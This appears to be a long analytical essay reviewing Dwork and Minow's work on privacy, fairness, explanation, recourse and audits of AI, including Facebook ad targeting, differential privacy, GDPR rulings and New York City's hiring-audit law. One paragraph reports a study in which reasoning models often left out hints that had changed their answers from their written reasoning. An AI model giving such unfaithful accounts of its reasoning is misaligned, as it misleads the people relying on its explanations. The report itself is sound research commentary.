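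Meta compares this policy with what it already does when people like a page. In an example that MacRumors (2025) reports, someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for hiking boots. Liking a page could reveal the same interest, but people also tell a chatbot things they would never reveal that way, including why they want something and what worries them. A company that sells advertising gains when its chatbot draws out such details, even if a short answer would have served the user better. The policy therefore gives Meta a reason to design its chatbot to draw them out, though it doesn't prove that Meta does so.

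### Four meanings of privacy

Dwork and Minow distinguish four things that people mean by privacy:

- seclusion, or keeping oneself and one's information hidden
- control over one's information and who sees it
- freedom to make personal decisions without interference
- protection from discrimination based on information about oneself

They say all four matter in the case of Tim Stobierski, who saw an advertisement for a gay cruise on his Facebook page while showing his new boss how to use the site. Stobierski (2018), in *Facebook ads outed me to my boss*, explains that this happened in 2014, when he had told nobody that he was attracted to men. His profile listed him as interested in women. He concluded that Facebook had tracked his browsing with cookies and pixels, small files and pieces of code that record visits to other websites.

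Stobierski's case is most clearly a loss of control. He had been careful about what he put on Facebook, but the company combined his profile with information about what he had done elsewhere. He also lost some seclusion, because Facebook's software had detected something he had hidden from everyone he knew.

The other two meanings fit less well. Stobierski writes that the advertisers took away his decision about whether to come out, but he isn't sure that his boss saw the advertisement. She never mentioned it, though he thinks she later went out of her way to seem accepting. If she missed it, the decision was still his, and he came out two years later. He also reports no discrimination. The danger was still real, because another boss might have dismissed him, and advertisers can use the same categories to exclude people. Hitlin and colleagues note that in 2018 Facebook agreed with Washington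 State's attorney general to stop letting advertisers unlawfully exclude users by race, religion or sexual orientation.

Meta says in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac that it does not use chatbot conversations about sexual orientation, health, religion or politics to show advertisements. Stobierski had confided in nobody, but this policy would help someone who confided in the chatbot. It might not help someone who asked only about holidays and music, if those interests together predicted an interest in gay cruises.

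### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which the essay leaves out, is a condition on how an analyst computes results from a collection of people's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them includes a certain person's data and the other does not. An analysis M, which uses some randomness, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

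for every such pair, whichever of the two includes the person, and for every set S of possible results. The number ε limits the privacy loss, and a smaller ε gives more protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a study's results will lead an insurer to raise your premium if you stay out of the study. If you take part, the chance is at most about 1.1 per cent.

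One way to meet the condition is to add random noise. Suppose a company wants to publish how many people clicked on an advertisement. One person can change the count by at most 1. With ε at 0.1, noise with an average size of about 10 is enough to hide that difference, and it barely changes a count in the thousands.

Privacy losses accumulate when analysts publish many results. Davidson College's *Privacy Pioneer Cynthia Dwork Delivers Bernard Lecture on Data Protection* (2026) describes a lecture in which Dwork compared each statistic to a small X-ray, which does little damage alone but can do a great deal in combination with others. Ten analyses, each with an ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1, which raises the limit on the insurance risk from 1.1 to about 2.7 per cent. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect people's answers to the 2020 census.

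Differential privacy would not have protected Stobierski. Suppose that Facebook had studied 100,000 people who visited certain websites and found that 2,000 of them clicked on advertisements for gay cruises. Adding noise of about 10 to that count would change the click rate of 2 per cent by only 0.01 of a percentage point, and leaving Stobierski out would change it even less. Facebook could then have noticed that he visited the same websites and shown him the advertisement. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Professor Cynthia Dwork’s Acceptance Remarks* (2026), Dwork explains that the aim is to ensure that anything people can learn from the data, they could also learn if the individual had opted out. Even without Stobierski's data, Facebook could have learned the pattern that exposed him.

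Facebook could in principle apply the condition to the choice of advertisement as well. With ε at 0.1, Stobierski's browsing could then have raised his chance of seeing the cruise advertisement by at most about a tenth. That would have protected him but made targeting nearly useless, so an advertising company has little reason to do it.

### Privacy without fairness

The essay's endnotes cite *It's Not Privacy and It's Not Fair* (2013), which Dwork wrote with the privacy scholar Deirdre Mulligan. They argued that classifying people with big data raises questions of fairness that protecting privacy does not settle. Privacy measures can even hide unfair treatment by removing the data on race or gender needed to detect it.

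Suppose a company shows an advertisement for a well-paid job to 150 of 500 men and 50 of 500 women. If it keeps no record of sex, an auditor sees only that 200 of 1,000 people saw the advertisement. With those records, the auditor can see that 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women saw it. Differential privacy is less of an obstacle here than deleting the records, because adding noise of about 10 people to each count shifts each rate by only about 2 percentage points and leaves the gap obvious. But in a group of 20 people, the same noise could hide almost any difference. Someone also still has to collect the sensitive information, which people who fear discrimination may not want to give.

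Dwork and Minow apply this argument to Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), Google's plan for targeting advertisements without tracking individuals from site to site. The Chrome browser would use a person's recent browsing to place them in a group of thousands with similar habits, and websites would see only the group's number. Google presented this as a gain for privacy because the browsing history would stay on the person's computer. Dwork and Minow object that the browser would sort people just as advertising networks had.

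They are right about people in Stobierski's position. FLoC would have kept the list of websites he visited on his computer, but if many people in his group clicked on advertisements for gay cruises, he could still have seen the same advertisement in front of his boss. An auditor also could not have determined from the group numbers alone whether the groups divided people by race or sexual orientation.

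Google abandoned FLoC in January 2022, shortly before the essay appeared, and replaced it with Topics, a system in which the browser shared a few of a user's broad interests with advertisers. The list of possible interests left out sensitive subjects such as race. In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire Topics too. By then it had also given up its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, so advertisers could keep using the kind of tracking that Stobierski blamed for his cruise advertisement.

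## Participation, explanation, recourse and competition for trust

### Participation

People accept a court's decision more readily when they have had a chance to put their case, even if they lose. Psychologists call this procedural justice. Drawing on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and others, Dwork and Minow write that people trust a legal system more when they have real choices in it, for example in a trial or on a panel that reviews police conduct. They add that being heard makes people feel valued whether or not it changes the result. Defendants, parents and social media users have few such roles in AI, and Dwork and Minow want to involve them in its design.

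They then cite an experiment with the opposite result. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. The researchers had drawn boxes around human faces, with deliberate mistakes in 18 photographs, and presented the boxes as a program's work. About half the participants corrected the mistakes by deleting or adding boxes, and the researchers told them that the program would learn from this between rounds. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and expected their answers to go to the researchers at the end. In each group, the program's apparent accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

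The people who made corrections trusted the program less, even when it seemed to improve (F(1,147) = 7.61, effect size 0.049). A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time if corrections had no effect on trust, but it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Dwork and Minow suggest that making corrections may have exposed people to the scope of the program's inaccuracies, but that can't be quite right, because everyone saw 18 mistakes and had to judge every photograph. Honeycutt and colleagues have a better explanation, that fixing a mistake takes more effort than noticing it and so makes the mistake easier to remember.

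Their later work makes the finding look less secure. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) report three experiments. The first reused some of the 2020 data and added new participants, bringing the total to 107, to separate the effect of correcting boxes from the effect of believing that the program was learning. Neither had a significant effect on trust, although they write in the abstract that feedback lowered it. People who corrected boxes did take a more negative view of how the program had changed over time.

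In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a program sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced its decision. Some participants could change the list. Giving this feedback made no significant difference to trust here either. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, while whether a box contains a face is not. They may be right, but they never varied subjectivity within a single experiment, and the text program, unlike the face detector, also gave reasons for its answers.

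None of this is much evidence for or against what Dwork and Minow propose. The participants had no stake in whether a program could find a face, and the researchers asked them whether it was reliable, competent and easy to follow, not whether it treated anyone fairly. A parent who helps to design a child protection score might persuade the agency to use a better proxy before it scores any families. A person who appeals against a decision is trying to put right something that has happened to them. The participants, who were paid modestly to correct 18 photographs for a researcher, were doing something closer to quality control.

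Participation may also increase trust too easily. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list the desire for agency among the reasons people prefer human judgment even where an algorithm does better. Honeycutt and colleagues cite earlier research in which even a little control made people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. A company could therefore gain unwarranted trust by giving users a slider that changes almost nothing.

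Resentment of sham consultation can protect people only if they notice the sham. In older studies of human teams, which Honeycutt and colleagues also cite, people's trust fell when the decision-maker ignored the views they had given. But in the first of the 2026 experiments, the program ignored some participants' feedback after the researchers had told them it was learning. On average, these participants rated their agreement that it used their feedback correctly at 4.71 out of 7. An agency that consults the public should therefore publish what it changed as a result.

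### Explanation

Dwork and Minow doubt that disclosing a learned algorithm would explain its results, even to experts, because the algorithm generates features that "almost always are not humanly understandable".

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to the assumption that high-stakes programs have to be like this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that designers should use models that people can read in the first place. One example predicts whether a defendant will face re-arrest within two years. It predicts re-arrest for

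- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

and for nobody else. On records from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use. A 22-year-old with two earlier offences can see which rule applies and check whether the court has the right age and the right record. Anyone can also see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and object to it. The rules still predict re-arrest instead of reoffending, so a readable model can have a bad proxy, but at least the proxy is in plain view.

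Readable rules are much harder to write for photographs of tumours, where the data are millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Dwork and Minow are right to be pessimistic about programs that use such data. But they are too pessimistic about scores computed from a table of ages, grades or past offences, which are most of the scores they worry about.

Understanding a program does not always help people use it well. Sunstein and Gaffe treat the net effect of interpretability as an open question and cite a study by Timothy DeStefano and colleagues at a fashion company, where staff used a program to decide how many products to send to each shop. The staff were more likely to overrule a program they could understand than one they couldn't, and they made worse decisions as a result, because they were too confident that they could spot its mistakes. They accepted the opaque program partly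 because they knew colleagues had helped to develop and test it, which lends some support to participation.

Language models raise a newer problem because they can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, but the experiment shows why a lender should not give a chatbot's explanation as the reason for refusing a loan without checking it independently.

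Despite their doubts, Dwork and Minow recommend "useable explanations" at the end of the essay. They may have in mind the six types of explanation described by an Alan Turing Institute project, which they cite in an endnote. These include who is responsible for a system and whom to contact for a human review. Someone who has lost a benefit can do more with a name, a telephone number and a copy of the record than with the weights of a neural network.

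### Recourse

Dwork and Minow argue that spending on recourse should match the risk of error and bias, because otherwise the people a system judges bear all that risk. They expect designers to object that review is too expensive or too difficult at the scale AI makes possible, and they reply that such designers are "scaling irresponsibly".

Some invented figures show why this answer is often fair. Suppose a caseworker costs an agency $40 per decision and a program costs $2. If one person in twenty appeals, and each appeal takes $200 of an official's time, appeals add $10 per decision. The program then costs $12, still far less than the caseworker. If the agency makes a hundred times as many decisions, it will receive about a hundred times as many appeals, but its savings will grow just as much. An agency in this position that says it can't afford appeals can in fact afford them, but would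 rather save the $10 per decision.

The answer is less convincing for a social media company that earns a fraction of a cent from each post. Human review of every disputed removal could cost far more than the posts bring in. But the principle ties spending to the harm, so a second automated check may be enough for a deleted joke, while someone who loses the account they use to run a business should be able to reach a person.

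European law already includes such a right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

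The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A decision may still fall outside the article if an employee gives the score only moderate weight. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers some decisions in which humans take part, but it gives people a right to an explanation, not to a new decision.

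In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that a company could instead say how far different data would have changed the result. This partly answers the essay's doubt about explanation, because a company can work out that a higher income would have led to approval without understanding every feature inside the program. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

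A right to contest a decision is most useful when there is something definite to correct, such as a debt recorded against the wrong person. A student given a 0.7 chance of graduating can prove that the college recorded the wrong grade, but she can't prove that 0.7 is wrong, because individual probabilities are so hard to check. Her appeal has to be about whether the college should use the score this way at all. Dwork and Minow also point out that a chance to appeal to a human is insufficient for people who don't know they have been scored.

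### X-rays and competition for trust

People who never find out about a score can't check it themselves, so an outsider has to. Dwork and Minow want independent experts to get the information they need for audits, and want firms to compete for trust with external monitors overseeing them. Their historical model is the X-ray, which they think won the public's trust through regulation.

Their endnote for this cites a 2004 conference paper on how the public perceives radiation and other risks, but the history does not fit the story very well. Much of the public was delighted with X-rays after Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. The first people harmed were those who worked with the rays, such as Thomas Edison's assistant Clarence Dally, who died of cancer in 1904. Radiologists and physicists did much of the early work on safety standards. From the 1920s to the 1950s, shoe shops in America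 and Europe X-rayed customers' feet, often children's, to see whether shoes fitted. So many people trusted X-rays before they were adequately regulated, and some of that trust was misplaced. The history still supports outside checks, but at least as much to correct excessive trust as to reduce distrust.

The shoe shops also show how competition can encourage a dangerous practice. Customers could see the bones of their feet on a screen but had no way to tell how much radiation they were getting, so a shop gained more from installing a machine than from refusing to.

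The economist George Akerlof described the general form of this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a carefully tested hiring program costs its vendor $15 per applicant and is worth $20 to an employer, while a careless one costs $5 and is worth $8. An employer who can't tell them apart, and thinks half are careful, will pay at most $14. At that price the careful vendor loses a dollar on every applicant and eventually stops selling. The employer can then buy only careless programs, though both sides would have gained from trading the careful one at $17. A reliable rating would solve the problem by showing the employer which programs are careful.

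That case for ratings covers only the buyer's interests. The employer chooses the program, and may be satisfied with one that unfairly rejects older applicants if it still finds enough good staff. Applicants can hardly choose a different algorithm, so a rating will protect them only if it measures what matters to them and somebody can penalise a bad result.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make one such measure public. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

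Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the impact ratio, the audits' central statistic. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audits cover sex and race but not age or disability.

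Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a search for these documents, which the law requires. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 116 audits, in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

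Not all of those companies are breaking the law, since such software doesn't always include a tool the law covers. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* points out that employers escape the law if human managers play the main part in the decision. This gap is like the one "solely" creates in the GDPR, and here the employer is the first to judge whether the law applies. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company broke the law or had no duty to publish. The researchers call this "null compliance."

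Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the impact ratios from published audits in the *Null Compliance* sample were above 0.8, but these audits may overrepresent favourable results because employers with bad results have good reason not to publish them. Consumer Reports quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may consider breaking Local Law 144 "less risky" than publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

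Missing data can also hide problems. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.84. The tool also rejects another 200 applicants, none of whom stated their sex. If they were all women, the true rate for women is 420/1,200 = 0.35 and the ratio is 0.70. This case is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An auditor may never query the program directly, and so may miss faults that don't show up in old scores.

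The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's office said in a statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that applicants often don't know that AI has screened them. This makes them unlikely to complain, so a department that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

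Enforcement may be improving. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the city's response to the Comptroller. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner, more staff and money, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Tougher enforcement should make more audits public, but the department can't fail a tool because the audits have no pass mark.

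Local Law 144 reflects poorly on the remedy the essay proposes, but it is not a fair test of it. Dwork and Minow asked for independent experts with access to critical information, whereas under the law employers choose and pay the auditor and initially decide whether they need one.

### Rating AI developers

Ratings that don't depend on a company's consent avoid some of these problems. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, their models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because some companies gave the researchers information they had not published before. Public scores can apparently push firms to reveal more.

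The average fell back to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had revised the questions and made some harder, so the fall isn't a straightforward measure of growing secrecy. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM.

These scores measure openness, which is only part of trustworthiness, since a company can be open about a harmful product. They also seem to have little to do with popularity, because ChatGPT has far more users than anything IBM makes. Most people choosing a chatbot have never heard of the index and would struggle to say what a score of 40 meant for them. A hospital or government department can make better use of the index because it buys for thousands of people, has staff who can read the details, and can refuse a supplier that won't answer the questions.
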